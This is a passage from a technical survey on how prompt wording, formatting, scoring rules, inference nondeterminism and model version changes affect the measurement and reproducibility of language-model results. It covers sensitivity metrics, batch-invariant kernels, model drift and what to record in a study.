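The simplest measure is the spread, the accuracy of the best prompt minus that of the worst. It tends to grow with the number of prompts, because a larger set is more likely to contain an extreme one. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts uses every score and doesn't have this problem.

A third measure is how far the ranking of several models depends on the prompt. Spearman's rank correlation compares the rankings of $K$ models under two prompts:

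$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks. The result is 1 if both prompts put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in one of the orders gives 0.8.

All three measures use averages, so they can miss changes in individual answers. In this invented example, three prompts put the same six questions to one model:

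| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The spread and the standard deviation are both zero, yet the result on half the questions depends on the prompt. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed a measure that detects this. If $k$ of $n$ prompts lead to a right answer on a question, the share of prompt pairs that disagree about it is

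$$S = \frac{k(n-k)}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

and the sensitivity score is the average of $S$ over all questions. In the example, questions 3, 4 and 5 each score 2/3 and the others score 0, which gives an average of 0.33. Switching between two of these prompts therefore changes the result on a third of the questions.

Even this score misses a model that gives a different wrong answer to every wording. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore compare probabilities instead of correctness. For $N$ versions $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of a prompt and the model's responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$, their index is

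$$\psi = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j} \; \frac{\big|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\big|}{L_j}$$

where the mean runs over every pair of different versions, in both orders, and $L_j$ is the number of tokens in $y_j$. The index is zero if rewording the prompt never changes the probability of a response. On multiple-choice questions, the chat version of Llama-3-8B scored 1.05 when the template changed and 0.13 when only the wording did. On open-ended requests, the template mattered less (0.15) than the wording (0.41). The high multiple-choice figure needs some caution, because a model that obeys a template's request for a different answer format also gets a higher score.

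### Early findings

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, changed only the order of the solved examples in a prompt. Some orders gave results close to the best then known, while others did no better than random guessing. This happened with models of every size they tested, and an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

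*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested changes to formatting alone, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. On LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent few-shot formats. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. A format's performance on one model only weakly predicted its performance on another, so a test that uses one fixed format may favour the models that happen to suit it.

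Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *State of What Art?* that the wording of an instruction can change which model performs best. They tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, covering over 6.5 million instances, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis on training models to be less sensitive to how prompts are written.

### Whether the model or the scoring is at fault

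In *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argued that much of this sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each.

Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by taking the option the model gives the highest probability, without letting it write an answer. For questions about a story, a common rule counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Hua and colleagues compared such rules with a procedure in which the model writes its answer freely and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether that answer means the same as the reference.

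On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates when it was scored by comparing the probabilities it gave each answer option. The worst templates made a capable model look no better than guessing, which would give 25%. When the model wrote out its answers and a judge graded them, the standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005, and average accuracy was 90%.

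Model rankings also became more stable. The first two columns of figures below give the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. As a check, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The last column gives the share of questions on which all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong.

| Benchmark | Rule-based scoring | Model as judge | All 12 templates agree |
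|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

For the first three benchmarks, both correlations come from the same four open models. For GPQA-Diamond, Hua and colleagues emphasise a higher correlation, 0.90, which also includes three commercial models. Among the four open models alone, rankings on that benchmark still changed considerably from one template to another.

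The MATH result shows that scoring can be stable without a model as judge. A rule that uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions gave almost the same rank correlation as the judge did. For multiple-choice tests, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to compute the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option and count only the best one.

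Hua and colleagues also tested an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 with the new procedure, so the improvement is not due only to newer models being steadier. Llama-2-7B-Chat is from the same family as the model with the 76-point gap, but Hua and colleagues did not rerun the formatting experiment itself, so it is unclear how much of that gap came from scoring.

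A model used as a judge has its own prompt, and the wording of that prompt can change its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between a judge's verdicts when researchers paraphrased its instructions. Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task, comparing an answer with a known reference. It agreed closely with the students overall, but less so on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed more with one another.

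The students' marks are the best evidence that the model itself has some sensitivity to the template. All 12 templates led to the same result on only 73% of questions overall and 52% on GPQA-Diamond. Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence of stability. One differing result among the 12 is enough to break the agreement, and their other statistics imply that any two templates disagreed on at most about 9% of questions on average, or 16% on GPQA-Diamond.

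Disagreements of this size have little effect on an average. Suppose two templates give different results on 100 of 1,000 questions, and each difference is equally likely to favour either template. Their accuracies will typically differ by $\sqrt{100}/1{,}000$, or one percentage point. Better scoring therefore removes most of the apparent sensitivity in averages, but individual answers still change.

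A researcher comparing models on thousands of questions can often ignore the remaining changes, but they can matter to a person who asks one question and gets one answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also raises a concern about fairness, since people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect, culture and command of the language.

### Templates that suit some questions and not others

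If one template were simply better than another, it would help on most questions. Sadrieh tested this on 11 datasets with models from the Llama and Qwen families, after training them in several ways. The global gap is the difference in average score between the best and worst templates for a dataset. The local gap takes the best and worst templates for each question separately and averages the differences. Sadrieh then calculates

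$$\text{interaction} = 1 - \frac{\text{global gap}}{\text{local gap}}$$

In the six-question example, the global gap is 0 and the local gap is 0.5, so the interaction is 100%. In Sadrieh's experiments, the interaction averaged 54%. Sadrieh describes this as the share of per-example variability due to the interaction of phrasing and example. The interaction was above 70% on two of the tasks but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question. The larger models had lower averages, at 41% for Qwen3-8B and 66% for Qwen3-0.6B.

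The 54% is a ratio of two gaps, not a share of statistical variance, and the local gap is easy to inflate. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a question gets the largest possible gap if just one of the 15 templates scores differently from the rest. Questions that the model could easily get right or wrong therefore raise the figure, even if no wording particularly suits them.

Sadrieh's main metric, Rouge-L, also measures overlap in wording, the kind of scoring rule that Hua and colleagues criticise. But in the outputs that Sadrieh read, the models had followed the requested format, so those differences in score came from different answers. Comparing option probabilities narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates, whereas with Gemma-2 it widened the gap. That method can evidently hide sensitivity as well as exaggerate it, probably depending on how well the options fit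 the template.

The best template depends on the question, which limits what a search for a single prompt can achieve. In the six-question example, every template scores 67%, but choosing the right template for each question would score 83%. That would require a way to tell in advance which template will work.

### Why equivalent prompts lead to different outputs

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation based on the vectors that a model computes for a prompt. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors at some layer for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $y$ be the correct next token. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the rest of the model as a straight-line function near $h_0$, gives

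$$\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1 - h_0)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

$$\lVert \nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the vector, and the second is the distance between the two vectors. If the factors are 0.05 and 20, the log-probability can change by at most 1, so the probability can be multiplied or divided by up to 2.7.

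In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts rose from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the product of the two factors also rose. In contrast, an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models tend to push equivalent prompts apart, so these prompts are not guaranteed to produce equal output probabilities. When they forced the distance to zero at one layer, sensitivity fell.

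How far the vectors moved also depended on the type of edit. Changing the order of tokens moved them further than replacing a word with a synonym. On open-ended requests to Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved them further than stray spaces and punctuation, which moved them further than paraphrases of one to three words.

This account is plausible but incomplete. A high upper limit does not guarantee a large change, and the straight-line approximation is reliable only when the vectors are close. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They did not do this for the language model, since its vectors could be 70 apart. Vectors in transformers usually grow longer in later layers, which may explain part of the rise. The largest language model they tested had 4 billion weights.

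Zhuo and colleagues found that models are less sensitive to the prompt when they are more confident of the answer, which fits this account. If the right option has a probability of 90% and the next one 5%, a moderate change in probability won't alter the choice. If the probabilities are 45% and 40%, a small change can.

### Evidence from newer models

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, a second gave the model the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and a third asked for only the letter of the answer. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with the three prompts, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. Equivalence tests put the differences between prompts within 2 points for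 both models. However, scores so close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to make a difference.

The same study shows how a small test can make a model seem sensitive to the choice of prompt. On 77 questions, an 8-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

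Ku also shuffled the answer options. GPT-5's result changed on 5 of the 1,037 questions. The two small models' results changed on 25% and 30% of the questions, although each model's accuracy moved by less than a point. These models also often give conflicting answers when an identical prompt is repeated, so much of that change may be unrelated to the order of the options.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living subject or an object, also suggests that rewording has little effect on results. Paraphrasing 262 of the questions produced no statistically reliable shift in how often four models put the living subject first. Like the accuracy figures, this is an average and could hide changes in individual answers.

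Benchmark rankings look less stable when the prompt varies. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That count includes swaps between two closely matched models, and one such swap would still leave a rank correlation of 0.94. But adding quotation marks or blank lines lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67 in the zero-shot tests, so the order changed by more than one such swap.

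Wording can matter more in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of what models invent, tried five alternatives to its original prompt. One model averaged 5.16 with the original and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. Each alternative had only ten responses, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied open-ended requests on a much larger scale. They took 12,000 instructions, had a model write ten more versions of each, and ran all 132,000 prompts on Qwen-plus. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had scores that varied much less between versions, and a straight line relating the two accounted for 70% of the variance.

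Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but some of it follows from the scoring scale, since scores that average close to 100 cannot vary much. Their variations also included vague versions and versions padded with unrelated facts, which change more than the wording. The judge saw all 11 answers together, with instructions to use the full range and give different scores to even slightly different answers. These choices probably make the scores vary more than the usefulness of the answers does.

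### Ways to reduce sensitivity

Calibration corrects a model's bias towards particular answers without changing the prompt or the weights. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, put a meaningless input such as "N/A" into the template and recorded the probability of each permitted answer. In simplified form, the corrected probability of answer $y$ is

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P(y \mid p(x))}{P(y \mid p(\text{N/A}))}$$

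Suppose a prompt makes the model call "N/A" positive with a probability of 70% and negative with 30%. If a real review then gets 60% positive and 40% negative, calibration changes those figures to 39% and 61%, and the label becomes negative. On a news classification task with four solved examples, calibration raised GPT-3's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 10.9 points to 1.3. On a question classification task with eight examples, it raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 66.9%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 4.0 points to 6.5. The method needs a fixed list of answers and access to their probabilities, so it is little help with free text.

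Voting requires only the model's answers. A system runs several paraphrases of a prompt and takes the most common answer. In the six-question example, a majority vote gets five questions right, one more than any single prompt. Voting takes three calls per question instead of one, and it always gets a question wrong when most of the prompts do. For tasks with numerical outputs, the system can average the results instead.

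Training a model on paraphrased prompts moves the work of handling different wordings from prompting to training. Sadrieh trained models on 48 datasets, with several templates for each, and tested them on tasks they had not seen. Mixing all the templates at random gave the highest average score on three of four models but did little to make individual answers more consistent. This may be because the templates conflict during training. For 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B, at least two templates would have changed the weight in opposite directions, and averaging these changes reduced their size by about a fifth.

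Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES computes a separate update for each template and discards the smallest 20% of the changes. For each of the model's weights, it then checks whether the increases or the decreases add up to more, and averages only the changes in that direction. On two small models, this and a related method roughly halved the variation in scores between templates on the same question, although one of the models lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared on two 8-billion-weight models trained with LoRA adapters. A rival method that directly penalises inconsistency had the best results on Llama3.1-8B, but did worse than training on a single template on both Qwen models.

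Greater consistency doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the randomly mixed training had left a model especially inconsistent. Prompt-TIES made the model's answers identical across templates on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. The main measure of consistency leaves out questions that a model never gets right, so the score improves when a model goes from sometimes answering a question correctly to never doing so.

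A prompt writer can also make the request more specific. Xie and colleagues had a program add technical terms and explicit instructions to prompts. On programming tasks, the judge's average score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. On creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the average also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. Some of this stability comes from narrowing the task. For example, one original prompt asked for a function to sort a list, and the revised version named the sorting method.

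The first step before publishing a result is to read a sample of the answers marked wrong, because replacing a rigid scoring rule may remove most of the apparent sensitivity to wording and format. Reporting results over many prompts then shows how much sensitivity remains. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend averaging over a large set of prompts to measure robustness, and comparing models on their best prompts to choose one to build on. Comparing best prompts requires selecting them on a validation set and scoring them on a separate test set, or selection error will favour whichever model had more prompts to choose from.

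*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, lists the minimum a study should publish: the exact template, the settings for generating text, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. It would also help to report the share of questions on which the variants disagreed, because an average or standard deviation across prompts doesn't show it.

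## Whether a prompt's results can be reproduced

Publishing the exact template and settings doesn't guarantee that anyone else will get the same result. A prompt can produce a different output a minute later on the same model. A year later, the supplier may have updated the model or withdrawn it. The prompt may also worsen results instead of improving them on another company's model. Engineers now know how to make outputs repeatable on fixed hardware and software, but there is no comparable fix for changes to a supplier's model or for differences between models.

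### Sampling and seeds

Before picking a token, a model calculates a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The temperature $T$ controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1. The leading token has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99.995% at 0.1. At a temperature of 0, the formula no longer applies, and the program takes the token with the highest score.

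At temperatures above zero, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Its random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Fixing the seed therefore repeats the draws, as long as the probabilities stay the same. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, distinguishes the randomness of the draw from small numerical differences in the model's calculations. These differences can change the probabilities even when the seed is fixed. They can also change the output at temperature zero, where there is no random draw.

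### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which becomes 1250. Adding a second 23.4 shows why the order matters:

$$(1230 + 23.4) + 23.4 \;\to\; 1250 + 23.4 \;\to\; 1270$$

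$$1230 + (23.4 + 23.4) \;\to\; 1230 + 46.8 \;\to\; 1280$$

The exact total is 1276.8. The post reports a test in which eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, were added in 10,000 random orders with ordinary computer arithmetic, giving 102 different results.

Most language models run on GPUs, processors with many cores that work in parallel. The calculation that produces a token normally contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first, and 1,000 repetitions of one matrix multiplication on a GPU gave identical numbers. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of additions unpredictable too.

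The order depends on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. That would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the program may split each sum among several cores and then combine the results. This adds the numbers in a different order, with different rounding. The server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user cannot control what other people send.

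The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. A change in the last digit can then change which token scores higher, and the chosen token becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

To measure the effect, the lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an open model, with 1,000 tokens per completion. It got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 992 must have diverged from one another later in the text.

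Long outputs are less likely than short ones to be reproduced exactly. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 10-token answer would come out the same 99% of the time and a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. A prompt that asks for a single label may therefore seem perfectly repeatable at temperature zero, while one that asks for reasoning first does not.

### The cost of identical outputs

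A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. The lab solved the problem by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. An ordinary kernel computing attention over 1,000 earlier tokens might split them into four parts of 250 to occupy four cores, and into a different number of parts under a different load. The new kernel always splits the tokens into blocks of 256, which gives three full blocks and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

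The batch-invariant kernels made the model slower. On a single GPU running Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models.

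Deterministic inference can slow a busy service more. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut the batch's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why deterministic inference is still mostly used for debugging and verification.

*CoRun* (2026) proposes keeping most of the fast kernels and having the server pad its batches and control their shapes. These kernels generally aren't batch-invariant, but most give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server can also cause differences in results, because how it divides a long prompt and which earlier calculations it reuses can both change the numbers that a kernel receives.

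By late 2026, researchers who ran open models themselves could turn on deterministic output in the two main open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. The feature is in beta in vLLM, whose *Batch Invariance* lists the models tested by its developers and warns of a possible loss of speed. SGLang's option, described in *Deterministic Inference*, is also off by default and makes outputs repeatable above temperature zero if the seed is the same. A second laboratory may still need the same GPU type and software versions, since Thinking Machines Lab notes that changing either can change the numerical results.

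Customers of commercial models have fewer options, and several current models don't offer temperature zero. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature from their requests. The Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5.1* says that the previous version accepts only a temperature of 1. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says to remove the setting unless the model's reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support. A study of these models has to run each prompt several times and report the average and the spread.

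### When the model behind a name changes

Some model names are aliases, which a supplier can later point at a different model. For example, the name "gpt-5.6" leads to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6. A dated name identifies one version. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists three dated versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and notes that the default can change with each release. Chat products offer less control over the version. ChatGPT changes regularly, and OpenAI has not always announced the changes or given them to all users at once.

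Suppliers also retire models. AWS promises to keep Claude Fable 5.1 available until at least September 1, 2027, with a final phase of at least six months. Once a supplier retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun an experiment on it.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues report that accuracy at judging whether a number was prime differed by up to 60% between versions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the paper that year that the models' behaviour had changed, but not their ability.

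A model's score on a test can change even when its ability hasn't. If every number in the test is prime, a version that calls every number prime scores 100% and a version that calls every number composite scores 0%, although neither can tell primes from other numbers. Rewording a prompt that has stopped working may help if only the model's behaviour has changed, but not if the model has lost the ability to do the task. It is now hard to test which of these happened to GPT-3.5, since OpenAI has withdrawn both of the versions in the study.

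Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tracked four GPT models for 18 months, up to December 2025, on predicting the bandgaps of materials. A material's bandgap, measured in electronvolts (eV), helps determine how well it conducts electricity. The prompt templates and test compounds stayed the same throughout. The researchers measured the root mean square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, and how far it moved from its average over the period.

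| Model | Average error (eV) | Largest deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues trace the GPT-4o figure to a change on November 20, 2024, which altered the model's performance within a day. They call the update undocumented, but Michaelov and colleagues list a GPT-4o version with the same date. Requesting an earlier version by its dated name would probably have avoided the change for a while.

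The smaller figures are harder to interpret. Each prediction was the most common answer in ten runs at a temperature of 0.1, so some randomness remained. The published table doesn't show how much the error would have varied between two tests on the same day, and a deviation of 9% may have occurred without any change to the model. The GPT-4o result is strong evidence that an update can change a score a great deal, but the other results are weak evidence of steady drift.

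### What scientists can infer from closed models

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models, which take in text and return text through a hidden procedure, are unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or explains language models. They give three reasons:

- **Versions.** The model may change between one test and the next, so earlier outputs may say little about later ones.
- **Hidden parts.** A web search, a filter or the supplier's own system prompt may be responsible for a result. Few suppliers publish any of their system prompts, so a person who types into a chat product usually doesn't know the whole prompt that the model received.
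- **Missing information.** Many tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences, and closed models seldom reveal these. Asking the model which sentence is better is a different test.

They accept closed models for existence proofs, which show only that some system did something once, and for producing solutions that others can check independently, such as mathematical proofs. A single working prompt is an existence proof that a model can do a task, but a claim that one prompt is better than another is a prediction about later runs. By this standard, many results about prompt optimizers are less secure than they look because they come from closed models such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

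Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to be able to reject a paper that uses a closed model without justification. The usual defences of closed models are that they perform best and are easier to use. Michaelov and colleagues answer that better performance is hard to verify without a stable version, and that several companies now run open models for customers at low cost.

That objection is too strong for some studies of prompts. If a researcher runs two prompts on the same questions, on the same day, on one dated version of a system, and one prompt clearly does better, the result remains evidence that the wording mattered for that system, even after the supplier retires it. Others can test whether the effect appears on other systems. A developer also needs to know which prompt works on the model their product uses. The objection is much stronger against explanations of why a prompt works.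 If a prompt does better on a closed system, an outsider can't tell whether it affected the language model or some other component.

A supplier can also meet some of the conditions without meeting all of them. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no supplier that let users choose an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable period and gave trustworthy assurances of both. AWS's retirement terms meet the conditions in part, but they don't promise that every component around the model will stay the same.

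### Moving a prompt to another model

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, gave the same mathematics questions to five small open models, using nine prompting strategies. Chain of Thought asks the model to think step by step. Chain of Draft asks for a minimal draft with at most five words per step. Changing from the first to the second had opposite effects on two of the models:

| Model | Chain of Thought | Chain of Draft | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong |
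|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini Reasoning | 83 of 120 | 98 of 120 | 20 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 of 120 | 56 of 120 | 5 | 37 |

The ranking of all nine strategies also varied between models. Among the four models that did reasonably well, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.39. It was 0.83 for Gemma and Llama, so a strategy that did well on one usually did well on the other, but −0.14 for Gemma and Phi.

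Zhang and Zhang then used 60 new questions to compare a similar request, for at most three short lines of reasoning, with a prompt asking for full reasoning. Qwen followed the instruction so closely that its typical output was about four tokens long, and its accuracy fell by 51 points on average over three runs. Phi typically wrote more than 900 tokens and never kept to three lines, yet its score rose from 37 to 45 in the first run.

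Phi's gain seems to have come largely from finishing within the output limit of 2,048 tokens. Seven of the eight newly correct answers were to questions on which Phi had run out of space with the full-reasoning prompt. In a follow-up test, Zhang and Zhang kept the full-reasoning prompt but reserved 128 tokens for a final answer. Phi then got 50 or 51 questions right, depending on the exact wording, compared with 38 for the full-reasoning prompt alone and 41 for the short one. Doubling the output limit also cut the short prompt's average gain from 18 points to 7. The short prompt might therefore help little in a system with a generous limit, even with the same model.

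Results can also vary a lot between runs with the same settings, even at temperature zero. In these experiments, the comparison on Phi gave gains of 13, 18 and 23 points in its three runs.

PromptBridge (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to automatically convert prompts for an old model into prompts for a new one. According to Zhang and Zhang, it learns the conversion from pairs of prompts, one calibrated for each model. It therefore needs some prompts that already suit the new model.

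Some prompts work on another model without conversion, as GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B did on GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA's prompts tend to contain facts about the task, whereas Chain of Draft changes how a model reasons, and models learned to reason in different ways. Prompts that supply facts may therefore transfer better than prompts that prescribe a way of working, though none of these studies tested this directly.

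OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that old prompts often describe the process in too much detail, because earlier models needed more help, and that this can make the newer model's answers mechanical. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that the company recommends starting again with the smallest prompt that does the job. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI offers sample instructions based on the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra and tells developers to test them on the model they choose.

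According to Anthropic's guide, telling the model to "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning before it answered. In Anthropic's tests, the same instruction didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Reasoning counts towards the output limit, so a request that fitted a small limit on the old model may now reach that limit before the answer begins.

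Default settings can also change between models. Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 uses high effort, so the same request produces more reasoning on Fable 5.2, the newer model. Anthropic advises developers to repeat their evaluations after switching. Its guides are evidence that old prompts can get worse, but they give no figures for how often this happens.

A repeat evaluation needs enough questions to be useful. In one of Zhang and Zhang's examples, Qwen answered 27 of 30 trial questions correctly with a concise prompt and 24 with Chain of Thought. On the other 470 questions, it answered 322 correctly with the concise prompt and 339 with Chain of Thought.

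### What to record

A reader can check a result by scoring the saved outputs again, by rerunning the same prompt on the same model, or by testing the claim on new questions and models. Scoring saved outputs doesn't require access to the model, so it still works after the model is retired. Zhang and Zhang ran their scoring program again on 14,400 saved outputs and got the same verdict on every one.

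For a study or a safety audit, a useful record contains:

- **The prompt.** Save the full text of every request, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and chat formatting, and note any part that the supplier hides.
- **The model.** Give the exact version name and the dates of the test. For an open model, say where the files came from, identify them with a checksum and state their numerical precision. Also record which model actually answered, since Anthropic, for example, offers an option that sends declined requests to an older model.
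- **The settings.** List the temperature, seed, reasoning effort and output limit, including any left at their defaults.
- **The machinery.** Name the type of GPU, the serving program and its version, and say whether its deterministic mode was on.
- **The outputs.** Keep the raw text, the reason each output ended, and the code that extracted and scored the answers.
- **The repeats.** Say how many times each prompt ran and how much the results varied.
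- **The search.** Keep every prompt that the researchers tried, with its score.

Zhang and Zhang admit that they didn't fully record the model files, numerical precision and serving software for their earliest experiments, including the one with 120 questions. They recorded these details before starting the later experiments.

The last item on the list guards against a problem that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) compares to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives the desired result. Researchers in business strategy now use language models to label large collections of documents. The paper found that small choices, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of model, could change the outcome by 12 to 85 percentage points. Labelling is so cheap that a researcher could try many prompts and publish only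 the one that supports their theory. Readers might be able to reproduce that prompt's results exactly, but they would have no way of knowing about the others.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how many prompts, repeated samples and models to use, and how to combine the answers. With three prompts, five samples and two models, each document gets 30 labels. The spread of those labels shows how much the conclusion depends on choices that shouldn't affect it.

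Even with a complete record, researchers can't rerun a prompt on a retired model or see the components that a supplier keeps hidden. This makes reported failures harder to check than reported successes. If a model wrote a working program, anyone can still run that program after the model is retired. But if an evaluator reported that the model failed at a dangerous task, nobody can test whether a prompt the evaluator missed would have succeeded.

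Repeatable results can also be wrong. In Venugopal and colleagues' study, models without fine-tuning often gave nearly the same bandgap in all ten runs, and it was often far from the true value. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even a labelling model with 95% accuracy can lead researchers to wrong conclusions if its mistakes are related to what they are studying. Suppose a model tends to mislabel long company reports as optimistic, and large companies write longer reports. A study using those labels would then find that large companies are more optimistic, and rerunning it with the same prompt and model would give the same result. Detecting the error requires labels from another source, such as people who read a sample of the reports.

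## Keeping a pipeline of several prompts reliable

A prompt that gives repeatable results on its own can still fail as part of a pipeline. Take an online shop that answers customers' emails in five steps:

1. Classify the email as a delivery, refund or warranty question, or as something else.
2. Retrieve the relevant policies and the customer's order record.
3. Draft a reply and decide what the shop will do.
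4. Check the draft against the policies and the order.
5. Write the decision as a JSON record, which the shop's payment software reads.

One customer writes that a new kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for another kettle, not a refund.

### How errors combine

Suppose every step has to succeed. If $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ succeeds when all the earlier steps have, the whole pipeline succeeds with probability

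$$P = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4 \, p_5$$

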